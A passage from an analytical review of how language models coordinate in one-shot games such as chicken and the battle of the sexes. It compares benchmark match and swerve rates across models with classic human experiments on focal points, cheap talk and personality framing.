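| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| **Average** | **0.47** | **0.80** |

With 141 scenarios, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The rates for the two Claude models are clearly above the 50% limit. The rates for the two Gemini models are probably above it, and GPT-5.1's rate could easily be at it.

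Opus's rate of 68% is 18 points above the ceiling for equal players, so *g*²/2 in the gap formula must be at least 0.18. That means Opus's rates of insisting for the two parties differ by at least 60 percentage points in a typical scenario. For example, a model that insisted 80% of the time for one party and 20% for the other would score exactly 68%. So Opus usually leans toward one of the two options, whichever party it is advising.

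It isn't known why Opus leans that way. It may judge the options on their merits. If the two parties disagree about a technical standard and one standard looks safer, a conscientious adviser might recommend the safer one to both. That recommendation would count as insisting for one client and yielding for the other, even though the adviser never considered who ought to give way. This is a guess, but it fits the benchmark's high-stakes stories. If it's right, a good match rate would be weak evidence of how Opus handles a plain conflict of preferences.

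GPT-5 Nano is at the other extreme, with a match rate of 23%. If it insisted at one constant rate for both sides in every scenario, it would have to insist about 87% or 13% of the time to get that result. A model that nearly always gave way would fail to match itself just as often as one that nearly always insisted, so the match rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

GPT-5 Nano's other scores make insisting the likelier explanation. In the chicken stories, it swerved for both sides in only 59% of scenarios, the lowest rate of the five OpenAI models. It also matched in 85% of the pure coordination scenarios, so it can usually find a common option when neither side has a favourite, but has trouble when the two sides want different things. This evidence is indirect. Counting how often both sides insisted and how often both gave way would settle the question.

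GPT-5.2's results are more surprising, because it swerved for both sides in 97% of the chicken scenarios but matched in only 40% here. A strong tendency to yield would explain both results. So would a cautious model that swerves to avoid disaster but otherwise pursues each client's interests, because a mismatch in this game is disappointing but not disastrous. The chicken result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 fails to match here by insisting or by giving way.

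Some of the misses at the bottom of the table are unreadable answers rather than choices. If Qwen3 30B's share of unreadable answers here was the 23% estimated for all six games, it matched in about 36% of the scenarios it answered readably.

### Why 47% does not show that models randomise

The average of 47% is close to the rate expected at the mixed equilibrium, where two players match in 48.4% of games with payoffs of 10 and 7, and in 44.4% with payoffs of 2 and 1. Since quite different payoffs lead to similar rates, the average alone doesn't show that the models were mixing as the theory prescribes.

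The models couldn't work out the equilibrium mixture because the main test didn't show them the payoffs. The spread between models is also evidence against the idea that they play the mixed equilibrium. If they all played it in the same 141 games, their match rates would differ only by sampling error, yet seven of the 15 are more than two standard errors from the average. GPT-5 Nano's 23% would be an equilibrium rate only if a player's favourite match were worth about six and a half times as much as the other match. The average is close to the equilibrium rate because some models do better than chance and others do worse.

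A model can also reach 47% without any randomness if it has one fixed answer for each side of each scenario and those two answers match in 47% of scenarios.

In the benchmark's repeated runs, 92% of the draws gave the most common choice, which fits fixed answers better than mixing. A player who chose afresh each time, insisting with a probability of 58.8%, would give its most common answer in only about 70% of draws, on average, in a set of five.

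That 92% pools all the games, and models may answer less consistently in the battle of the sexes than in the others. On the 50 scenarios that Cobben and colleagues reran for this game, a model's match rate typically varied by just under six points (one standard deviation) from run to run, compared with about two in chicken. The variation would be about seven points if every match were a coin toss, and about five if each answer came out the same way 92% of the time. The observed figure is between the two, and five runs per model are too few to estimate it much more precisely. Some models probably do switch between the two options in this game, but that is very different from mixing them in the proportions that make an opponent indifferent.

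### How much shared cues can do

Pure coordination games show how well models use a common cue when their interests don't conflict. Two players choosing at random would match half the time. The models matched 80% of the time on average when they read only the stories, and 85% when the prompt also gave the payoffs.

Part of this success comes from the order in which the options are listed. Cobben and colleagues observed that models tend to choose whichever option comes first, which produces a match if both sides see the same order. When they reran the scenarios with payoffs in a random order, the match rate fell by 10.5 points on average, to roughly 75%. It fell by only three to six points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so these models relied more on what the options were than on their position.

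About a third of the advantage over chance came from the order of the options, and the rest remained when the options were shuffled. That remainder presumably comes from the content of the scenarios, for example when one option is the established standard or sounds more natural. Economists call such an option a focal point. Thomas Schelling introduced the idea to explain how people who can't communicate manage to meet.

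That test used pure coordination, however, where a player who spots the cue loses nothing by following it. In the battle of the sexes, one side has to give up its preferred option to follow the cue, and it has to believe that the other side will follow the cue too. The drop in the average from 80% to 47% suggests that the conflict of interest overrides many cues that would otherwise have worked, although the two games also use different stories. The test doesn't show how much of the Claude models' 68% and 66% would remain if the order changed. Sonnet's small loss in pure coordination is some reason to expect that it would keep most of its score.

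Two deployed agents that agree because both choose the first item on a list will stop agreeing when their lists are in different orders. Agreement based on a cue in the content of the problem is more reliable, provided that both agents get the same description of it.

### Affonso's pooled coordination rates

Affonso's ten-round experiments include the battle of the sexes with the same payoffs of 10, 7 and 0, in two versions that swap which option favours which player. The swap guards against a habit of choosing a particular letter, as Llama 2 did. Affonso defines two measures that would be useful here: the coordination rate, which is the share of rounds in which the choices match, and the preferred-option rate, which is the share in which a model chooses the option that would pay it more in a match. The second would distinguish rounds in which both players insist on their preferred option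 from rounds in which both give way, which GT-HarmBench's match rate can't do.

But the paper reports neither measure for the battle of the sexes alone. Its published range, from 0.62 to 0.85 across the 25 models, pools six games. These are the two versions of the battle of the sexes, two stag hunts (in which both players do best by taking the same risk together), a focal point game and matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so a high match rate isn't a success for the pair.

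A pooled rate reveals little about how a model plays battle of the sexes. If the six games count equally, a model with a pooled rate of 0.62 could have matched in none of its battle of the sexes rounds or in all of them, while a model at 0.85 must have matched in at least 55% of them. Matching that often would still not show that the model read a shared cue, because players who can see the history of a ten-round game can take turns or settle on one option after a few misses.

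Affonso reads the narrow range as a sign that models from different developers converge on coordination. The standard deviation across models is only 6% of the average, compared with about 26% in GT-HarmBench's one-shot battle of the sexes. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in models, prompts and number of rounds. But it suggests that the convergence comes partly from averaging over rounds and over easier games, and that two models with similar coordination scores may behave very differently when they have one chance to agree and the players have different preferred outcomes.

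## How people play these games, and how closely models match them

People aren't reliably good at either game. In the battle of the sexes, a one-dollar conflict of interest is enough to make them fail to match about half the time, so the models' average match rate of 47% in GT-HarmBench is close to the human rate. In a mild version of chicken, people swerve only 40% of the time.

### A one-dollar conflict of interest

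Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people to choose between the famous Sears Tower and another Chicago skyscraper. Partners chose without talking to each other, and both would get $100 if they named the same building. Of 60 subjects, 90% chose the Sears Tower. Two people drawn at random from such a group would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

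Another 99 subjects faced the same problem, except that a match now paid one player $101 and the other $100, and each player earned the extra dollar at a different building. The share choosing the Sears Tower fell to 60%, even though the tower was as famous as before and matching there paid a player at most a dollar less than matching at the other building. If the two roles were equally common, random pairs would match at most 52% of the time, and less often if the roles leaned toward different buildings.

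To explain such failures, Crawford and colleagues use level-k thinking, the idea that people reason a few steps ahead and then stop. In its simplest form, a level-1 player assumes that the other player chooses at random, so she insists on her own favourite, where a match pays more. A level-2 player assumes that she faces a level-1 player, who will insist, so she yields. Two players at the same level therefore fail to match, while a level-1 player and a level-2 player succeed.

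If language models reason this way, a model and its own copy would tend to stop at the same step of reasoning. If both insist, thinking one step further would only make both yield, and they would still fail to coordinate. Nobody has shown that this is why models fail, but it is a reason to doubt that more reasoning alone would fix the problem.

Larger rewards don't seem to help people coordinate when their payoffs are unequal. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that people chose the obvious label more often at higher stakes when payoffs were equal, but that the match rate didn't change with the stakes when payoffs were unequal. That rate stayed close to the predictions of both the mixed equilibrium and level-k thinking, so the result doesn't show which of them describes how people chose.

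### Who gets to speak

Letting one person announce a plan helps much more. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, had people play a one-shot battle of the sexes under four conditions. Either nobody could send a message, one player could tell the other which action she planned to take, both players could do so once, or both could do so over three rounds. Economists call these messages cheap talk, which Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, defines as messages with no direct effect on payoffs.

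Messages significantly raised the share of games that ended in a pure equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues report that one-way messages worked best. Two-way messages led to more conflict, but one round of them still helped somewhat, and three rounds helped more.

The incentives explain why one speaker works better than two. A single speaker can announce her favourite, and a listener who believes her does best by going along. Since she wants to match, she then has no reason to choose anything else. If both players speak, each can announce their own favourite, which leaves them without an agreed choice and shows each that the other is inclined to insist. Further rounds give them more chances to make announcements that agree. In the match-rate formula from the previous section, the one-way message creates a gap between the players because the speaker insists and the listener yields.

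A difference between the players' roles can help them coordinate without any message. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993), Cooper and colleagues let one player choose between a certain payoff and playing the game. If the certain payoff is worth more to her than a match on the other player's favourite, turning it down makes sense only if she plans to choose her own favourite. The other player should infer this and choose it too. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction.

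The option changed how people played, but the experiment gave only limited support to forward induction. Part of the effect came from offering the option to only one player, which made that player stand out. People may have used this difference between the roles as a cue, without working out what turning down the money implied.

### Chicken at a games festival

The human data that best match a one-shot test of models in chicken come from a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016) reports 8,366 decisions that 541 visitors made on tablets. Each person played 13 to 18 rounds, each with a new random partner and a new payoff table. People saw how each round ended but couldn't reward or punish anyone for it. The screen labelled the two actions with colours instead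 of words like "cooperate".

Mutual cooperation (*R*) always paid 10 points and mutual defection (*P*) always paid 5. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator (*T*) ranged from 5 to 15, and the payoff for cooperating against a defector (*S*) ranged from 0 to 10, which gave 121 payoff tables. The 25 tables with *T* above 10 and *S* above 5 form the snowdrift region, where cooperating means swerving. In five of these, *S* equals *R*.

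In that region, people swerved 40% of the time (±2 percentage points). They cooperated in only 29% of prisoner's dilemmas, so it follows that many of them responded to the greater risk of the tough action in chicken.

Players still went straight more often than in the mixed equilibrium. Across the snowdrift tables, *T* − *R* and *S* − *P* both run from 1 to 5, so players swerve 50% of the time on average at equilibrium. Against opponents who go straight 60% of the time, swerving earns more on average than going straight in 17 of the 25 games. Randomly paired players who go straight at that rate crash in at least 36% of games, compared with about 28% at equilibrium.

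But the penalty for crashing in these games was small. A player who crashed got 5 points, at most 5 fewer than she would have got by swerving. Participants earned one raffle ticket for every 40 points, so a player lost at most an eighth of a ticket by crashing. The prizes were four shopping coupons worth 50 euros each. People who go straight when they have so little to lose might well swerve on a real road.

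People also differed sharply around the 40% average. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues used a clustering program to group the participants by how often they cooperated in each of four types of game, then found a simple rule that described each group. The table also shows what each rule implies in chicken.

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when | In chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | *S* is at least *T* | Goes straight |
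| Pessimist | 21% | *S* is above *P* | Swerves |
| Optimist | 20% | *R* is above *T* | Goes straight |
| Trustful | 17% | Always | Swerves |
| Undefined | 12% | At random | Does either |

If everyone followed these rules exactly, 44% of the choices in chicken would be swerves, close to the observed 40%. On this account, half of the people go straight whatever the exact payoffs. Optimists do it for a chance at the highest payoff, while the envious do it to avoid ending up with fewer points than their partner. Pessimists swerve to avoid the worst outcome, and trustful players seem to swerve because they expect cooperation in return. Each person's classification is rough, because the average participant played only about three games of each type.

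Only about a fifth of the people in Barcelona followed the pessimist's rule, which is the security strategy. The same rule would also explain how Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 played GT-HarmBench's bare payoff tables.

### Three small models on the same payoff tables

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, ran the Barcelona games on three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their human data are the records that Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues published, with the payoffs and the chosen action for every decision. (The newer paper describes the participants as 64.5% female and the original as 64.5% male, but they are the same people.)

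Cera Palatsi and colleagues had each model answer each of the 121 tables 20 times. They randomly labeled the actions A and B, and stressed in the prompt that the game had a single round with simultaneous choices. They then compared each model's 121 cooperation rates with the human rates and with the equilibrium.

| | Average cooperation, all games | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
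|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.78 | – |

Llama came closest to people and predicted their choices better than the equilibrium did. Qwen came closest to the equilibrium. Llama's fit may be even better than the table shows, because sampling noise could account for up to half of its mean squared difference from people. Each of Llama's rates is based on 20 answers, and each human rate on about 69 decisions.

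These figures cover all 121 games, though, and most of those aren't chicken. Cera Palatsi and colleagues give colour maps for the snowdrift region but no average for any model, and the overall fit still allows large errors there. Llama's mean squared difference from people is 0.031 across all the games. If its errors were no larger in the snowdrift games than elsewhere, its average there could be up to 18 percentage points from the human 40%. If all of the error fell in those 25 games, it could be off by 39 points.

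Chicken is also poorly suited to distinguishing a humanlike model from an equilibrium player, since the human and equilibrium averages are only ten points apart. A model that swerved in 45% of these games would be equally close to both. The rest of the grid separates them better, because equilibrium players never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperate in the harmony game, where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. People cooperated in 29% of prisoner's dilemma games and 80% of harmony games.

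The colour maps show some differences in shape. Llama cooperated less where *T* was above *R*, which includes chicken, and its rates changed abruptly between games, whereas the mixed equilibrium changes smoothly. Mistral's rates also fell where *T* rose above *R*, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues compare it to the optimist type. The resemblance is limited, because a true optimist would never cooperate in the 55 games where *T* is above *R*. Mistral's overall average was 0.72, so even if it cooperated every time in the other 66 games, it must have cooperated at least 39% of the time in these. People averaged about 35% in the chicken games and prisoner's dilemmas that make up most of this group.

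The results also depend heavily on how the researchers obtained the answers. When they asked Llama for a one-letter choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they asked for written reasoning, guided it step by step, and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic. They chose the prompts and the filter by looking for high cooperation in games where *S* is at least *T*. Chicken is not one of those games, so they weren't tuning its results to match the human ones.

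However, the filter was least effective around chicken. When a model kept giving flawed answers for a game, the researchers let some of them through unchecked, up to a quarter of the answers for that game. This happened more often at high values of *S* and *T*, which is where chicken lies on the Barcelona grid. Qwen also judged its own answers, so its close fit to the equilibrium should be checked with a different model as the filter.

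Cera Palatsi and colleagues told the models that the difference in points between players had no effect on the prize, because early versions of the prompt had led models to treat the games as contests and try to beat the other player. The people in Barcelona weren't told this, and the largest group of them, 30%, played as if the difference mattered. (In a raffle it does matter a little, because a rival's tickets reduce everyone else's chances.) The prompt also set the value of each point at 10 euros, so an imaginary crash could cost as much as 50 euros.

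### Populations, copies and unequal stakes

People and a model can both swerve 40% of the time and still produce different outcomes, even when the payoffs are identical. If 40% of people always swerve and 60% always go straight, two strangers from this population crash in 36% of their games, and exactly one of them swerves in 48%. If a person chosen at random instead plays an exact copy of herself, there is a 60% chance that they crash and no chance that only one swerves. A company that deploys one model on both sides of a standoff is closer to the second case.

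The 20 answers that each model gave per game are repeated draws from one system, not answers from 20 people. Every draw starts fresh, so nobody can follow an individual across the games to see whether they are an optimist or a pessimist. Llama's averages can resemble those of a mixed group of people without Llama containing a similar mix of types. A set of different models would be a more natural counterpart to a set of different people. For example, the split among the Granite models on OutplayArena resembles the one between the Barcelona types.

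The human figure of 40% can't be fairly compared with the results from GT-HarmBench, where the average model swerved for both parties in 77% of the chicken scenarios. In a crash, the Barcelona participants lost a fraction of a raffle ticket. In the GT-HarmBench scenarios, the risk is catastrophe, the payoffs are hidden, and the model is advising someone else. People might swerve just as often if they read the same scenarios. Until someone tests this, the gap doesn't show whether models are more timid than people.

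The comparison for the battle of the sexes is more limited. When players' interests began to conflict, the expected match rate between people in the skyscraper game fell from 82% to at most 52%. The models' average in GT-HarmBench fell from 80% in pure coordination to 47%. Because each drop comes from a single study, differences in wording and stakes between the studies matter less here than in a direct comparison of 52% with 47%. The stakes were also imaginary in both studies, since Crawford and colleagues' instructions began by asking subjects to imagine being matched with another student.

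The two drops may still have different causes. The two versions of the skyscraper game differed by only a dollar, whereas GT-HarmBench's two games also differ in their stories. The sessions in which people played against GPT-4 don't help to separate these causes, because they lasted ten rounds and never paired two people.

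## What makes a model yield or insist

Showing models only the payoffs, without a story, barely changes how most of them play chicken, but it halves the average rate at which models match in the battle of the sexes. Cobben and colleagues tested this on 14 models. Their comparison is the best evidence so far on what affects a model's choice, because it covers both games and each game is played only once. Researchers have also varied the size of the payoffs, the setting, the language of the prompt and the character the model plays, but mostly in games of ten or twenty rounds.

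### Adding numbers to the story

Cobben and colleagues also ran a version of their main test that added the numerical payoffs to the stories. Across chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the share of games that ended in a pure equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and utilitarian accuracy fell by 10.6 points.

The models reacted differently. Utilitarian accuracy fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It barely changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

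The pooled fall could have come entirely from the prisoner's dilemma. If every scenario counts equally, a fall of about 19 points in that game would produce the pooled figure even with no change in chicken. In the test that showed only the payoffs, utilitarian accuracy fell by 47 points in the prisoner's dilemma and rose by 2 in chicken, yet pooling the two games would show a fall of about 26 points. So the pooled result isn't evidence that visible numbers make models more aggressive in chicken.

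It's also unclear why the numbers matter. The stories already give the order of the outcomes, which is all a selfish player needs in the prisoner's dilemma. The leading models understand that order well enough to name the game, which GPT-5.2 did correctly for 96% of scenarios and Gemini 3 Flash for 97%. Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs trigger more self-interested reasoning. Or the numbers may make the prompt look like a textbook exercise whose expected answer is the equilibrium, which would lead to the same choices.

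### Removing the story

The table compares results from the stories with results from the bare payoff tables, where the actions are just "Action A" and "Action B". The payoff-only figures come from adding the published changes to the story results, so rounding may put them off by 0.01. (Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before this test.)

| Model | Chicken, utilitarian accuracy: story | Chicken: payoffs only | Battle of the sexes, match rate: story | Battle of the sexes: payoffs only |
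|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
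| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| **Average** | **0.77** | **0.79** | **0.46** | **0.23** |

In chicken, eight models scored between 0.92 and 0.94, about what a model that always swerves would get. In the battle of the sexes, 12 of the 14 matched less often than they had with the stories. Llama 3.2 3B was an outlier at 94%, but a model would get that score by repeating one label in nearly every game, as Llama seems to have done in chicken. The other models' average match rate fell from 47% with the stories to 18%.

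Without the stories, the two Claude models went from the best match rates to near the bottom. With the stories, Opus's rates of insisting for the two parties differed by at least 60 percentage points in a typical scenario. With only the payoffs, the gap can't have averaged more than 11 points. (The gap can't exceed the match rate, because it is at most the chance that the party who insists more often insists while the other yields, which is always a match.) So whatever drew Opus toward one option for both parties was in the story. This fits the guess that Opus judged the options on their merits, since an option called "Action A" has no merits to judge.

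The bare tables also show that conflicting interests reduce matching even without the different stories that GT-HarmBench tells for pure coordination and the battle of the sexes. The difference in match rates grew when those stories were removed. The same 14 models matched in about 97% of the pure coordination tables, presumably by both picking the same label, and in 23% of the battle of the sexes tables, where the same labels were available. The models stopped relying on this easy cue once they had something to gain from a different match, like the people who stopped agreeing on the Sears Tower over a single dollar.

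The low match rates in the battle of the sexes probably result from both sides insisting rather than both giving way. Most of these models defected on both sides in nearly every bare prisoner's dilemma, and a model that does so seems unlikely to give up its preferred concert. Cobben and colleagues also attribute failures in this game to both copies insisting. If both sides insist at the same rate, a match rate of 18% implies that each insists 90% of the time. That would be equilibrium play only if the preferred match were worth nine times as much as the other.

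These results also help explain why models swerve. The battle of the sexes and the stag hunt can show whether a model guards against the worst case or weighs the payoffs against an unpredictable opponent, which chicken and the prisoner's dilemma couldn't. When every mismatch in the battle of the sexes has the same payoff, neither option is safer, so guarding against the worst case gives no reason to insist. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to choose either option does have a reason to insist, because the preferred match has a higher payoff. In the stag hunt, where the more rewarding option is also the riskier one, Opus took the risk on both sides in 90% of the bare tables. A player who only guarded against the worst case would never take that risk. Opus therefore probably swerves because it has weighed the crash against the gain, not because it generally plays safe.

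### The cost of a crash

At the mixed equilibrium, players go straight less often as the crash payoff *P* falls. In the drivers' example, lowering *P* from −10 to −100 would cut each player's rate from 10% to 1%. Crashes would then be ten times worse but a hundred times rarer, so the average loss from them would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

The prediction is that if the crash is ten times worse, players will go straight about a tenth as often. Affonso's 38 games could test this because they include both an ordinary and a high-stakes version of chicken, but the published risk-taking index pools the two.

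Other things equal, a model that ignored the stakes and went straight in 18% of rounds in both versions would get the same index as one that went straight in 36% of ordinary rounds and none of the high-stakes rounds. Many models may also have gone straight so rarely in ordinary chicken that they could not become more careful when the stakes rose.

The evidence is better that models respond to the rank of the crash, which separates chicken from the prisoner's dilemma. On the bare tables, seven of the 14 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, defected on both sides in at least 99% of prisoner's dilemmas and swerved almost every time in chicken. So making the crash the worst outcome is enough to make these models yield.

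The closest experiment on payoff size used the prisoner's dilemma. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source program that runs games between language models, and uses it to test four models with payoffs stated as penalties. In the standard version, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other player received a penalty of 10. A "mild" version raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8 and changed nothing else, and on average all four models cooperated more. A "harsh" version kept the 8 but raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5, and they cooperated less than in the standard version.

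Both shifts are in the direction the chicken formula would predict for swerving. But these games lasted ten rounds, which gives even a selfish player a reason to avoid getting stuck in mutual defection. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that player would defect in all three versions. The experiment shows that the size of the payoffs can affect a model's choices, but it doesn't show how much more often a model would swerve in a single game of chicken if the crash were worse.

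### Changing the setting

In *Strategic behavior of large language models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari made an early attempt to separate the effect of the setting from that of the payoffs. Sun, Wu and colleagues summarise the results as significant biases in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), but the models Lorè and Heydari tested are now several generations old.

Later work hasn't properly repeated the comparison. Affonso registered a plan to vary the cover story, the model's stated goal and its personality, but did not run those conditions at scale. GT-HarmBench has hundreds of settings, but the payoffs also change from scenario to scenario, and its bare tables have no setting, so neither can show whether a model yields more readily in diplomacy than in business. A clean test would put the same chicken payoffs into several settings and count how often each model swerves.

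Buscemi and colleagues tried something like this with the prisoner's dilemma, turning it into a story about plane crash survivors on an uninhabited island who must decide whether to hunt together. The story described consequences such as starvation in words instead of numbers. Cooperation stayed about as high as before, but when asked, the models recognised the story as a prisoner's dilemma, so the result doesn't show whether they cooperated because they were inclined to or because they knew the game. GPT-4's play also stayed about the same when Akata and colleagues recast the battle of the sexes as a cooking competition.

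In GT-HarmBench, by contrast, the stories strongly affect some models' choices. Playing both sides, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached mutual cooperation in 75% of prisoner's dilemmas with the stories and in none without them, although adding numbers to the stories had barely changed its choices. The stories may matter more here because of their moral content. Many involve victims and duties, which can settle the choice whatever the other party does, whereas a cooking competition only relabels the same payoffs.

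### Language and assigned character

For the battle of the sexes, Buscemi and colleagues used the payoffs from the concert example (10, 7 and 0). They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in February 2025. The prompts were in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese or Mandarin Chinese, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. They told each player to be either "cooperative" or "selfish" and ran every combination. Pairs played ten rounds without exchanging messages.

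Selfish characters sharply reduced both coordination and payoffs, probably because two selfish players who each hold out for their favourite outcome both get nothing. But total scores over ten rounds don't show who gave way, or when.

The best pair for a single round may be one cooperative character and one selfish one. If "cooperative" makes a player yield, two cooperative players will fail to coordinate, just as two selfish ones do.

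The first round, averaged over languages and characters, is closer to one-shot play. GPT-4, Llama and Mistral tended to start on different options, while Claude matched more often. The gap widened with practice, and by the last round Claude matched almost every time and GPT-4 fairly often, while Llama still mostly failed.

French prompts produced more coordination than prompts in the other languages in all four models. The pattern doesn't carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, where the models generally did best in English and some did badly in French, so the result doesn't show that French makes models more cooperative in general. Buscemi and colleagues report these differences in charts and descriptions but don't give a first-round match rate for each language. For now, the result supports little more than testing a model in the language in which it will work.

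The main experiment on character in chicken is in *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), which gave models one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, described in a few lines of the prompt. An ENTJ "Commander", for instance, is goal-oriented and dislikes weakness. Most of the work used Llama 3.2 3B. The snowdrift payoffs were 5 for going straight against a swerver, 3 for mutual swerving, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. Across all pairings of types, players swerved 52.8% of the time on average, compared with 33% at the mixed equilibrium.

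The "feeling" types, whose descriptions stress harmony, swerved significantly more often than the "thinking" types, whose descriptions stress logic and efficiency, but their payoffs did not differ significantly. In Qiu's prisoner's dilemma, the thinking types earned more by exploiting the others. In chicken, crashes between players who refuse to swerve would offset that advantage.

The average payoff shows how often pairs crashed. With these payoffs, a pair earns 6 points in total if at least one player swerves and nothing if they crash, so a pair that never crashes averages 3 points per player per round. The average was 43.4 points over what appear to be 20 rounds, or 2.17 per round, which implies a crash rate of about 28%. Independent players who swerved 52.8% of the time would crash in only 22% of rounds. The extra crashes probably come from pairs of similar characters, since two thinking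 types are both likely to go straight. Players who copy each other's last move would also crash more often.

It is uncertain how much of this would hold in a single round, but a test on the prisoner's dilemma is encouraging. When Qiu removed the record of earlier rounds, so that each round was effectively a separate game, average cooperation stayed at 49%. When Qiu removed the personalities instead, it fell to 7%. Cooperation in that game therefore depended mostly on the assigned character and very little on the history. Qiu did not run either control on chicken.

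Llama 3.2 3B is also a weak model for testing strategy, since it named the right game for only 11% of scenarios on GT-HarmBench. It may respond to words such as "dislikes weakness" without accounting for how bad a crash is. Qiu found the same split between feeling and thinking types in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, though again in the prisoner's dilemma.

The behaviour of others nearby may also matter. Qiu placed 50 of these agents on networks, where each played its neighbours for 20 rounds and saw how often the neighbourhood had cooperated. Strangers in a one-shot game have no such information. By the same calculation, about 7% of encounters ended in a crash on a regular network, and about 16% on one where half the links had random endpoints.

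### What the models' reasoning shows

Cobben and colleagues also compared the reasons models wrote down in successful and unsuccessful games, where success meant reaching the highest total payoff. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to mark which of eight kinds of reasoning appeared in each of 12,255 traces from the two Claude models, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2.

Appeals to total welfare were 21 percentage points more common in the successful games, and appeals to fairness or the worse-off party were 13 points more common. Maximising one's own payoff was 27 points less common. Two human experts labelled 60 of the traces without seeing the outcomes, and all eight differences had the same direction in both experts' labels. The size of the differences is less certain, as one expert found payoff maximisation in 33% of the successful traces and 89% of the others, while the second found it in 76% and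 93%.

These figures can't establish that models do better because they think about everyone's welfare. A written reason may justify a choice that the model would have made anyway. Success also depends on both answers, so a generous trace counts as a failure if the model's answer for the other party spoils the outcome. Finally, success is measured by total welfare, so in the prisoner's dilemma, a model whose trace aims for the best total and whose choice follows that aim has already done its half of what counts as success.

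Differences between the models could produce the whole pattern. Opus reached the best total in 87% of all scenarios and Qwen3 30B in 33%, and Opus also appealed to total welfare more than any of the other three models. As a hypothetical example, Opus might do so in 60% of its traces and Qwen in 25%, with no connection between reasoning and outcome within either model. Welfare reasoning would still be about 20 percentage points more common in the successful games when the two models' results were pooled.

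Differences between the games could mislead in the same way. The published results break down the frequency of each kind of reasoning by game and, separately, by success, but not by both together. They therefore don't show whether welfare reasoning is associated with swerving within chicken, or with matching within the battle of the sexes.

Splitting the chicken traces by outcome wouldn't help much unless the analysis also compared each model's failures with its own successes. Qwen3 30B accounts for nearly two thirds of the four models' failures in chicken (some of them unreadable answers), so the split would mostly compare Qwen with the other three models.

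In the battle of the sexes, it isn't clear which way the effect should go. Both matches have the same total payoff, so maximising welfare gives a model no reason to choose one option over the other. Concern for the other side could also lead both players to yield, in which case they fail to match.

Experiments that change the reasoning directly are more informative. Buscemi and colleagues gave models selfish characters, and coordination fell. Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing also changed its play, though it helped in only one of the two roles. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on one-shot chicken, which would give the same model the same scenarios and tell it to consider both parties in one condition and only its client in the other.

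## Messages, commitments and mediators

Telling a language model that the other side will swerve makes crashes in chicken more common. When Cobben and colleagues added such a promise to the GT-HarmBench stories, the crash rate across six models rose from 6% to 26%, and when they added a binding contract it rose to 38%. A well-designed signal can instead settle who yields and leave both players better off than without it.

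### A signal that both players want to obey

The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. A device picks an outcome at random, using probabilities that both players know, and privately tells each player which action to take, but it can't enforce these instructions. The arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

The usual example is a game of chicken with these payoffs:

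| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Here *T* − *R* is 1 and *S* − *P* is 2, so at the mixed equilibrium each player goes straight a third of the time. They crash in one out of nine games, and each earns 4.67 on average.

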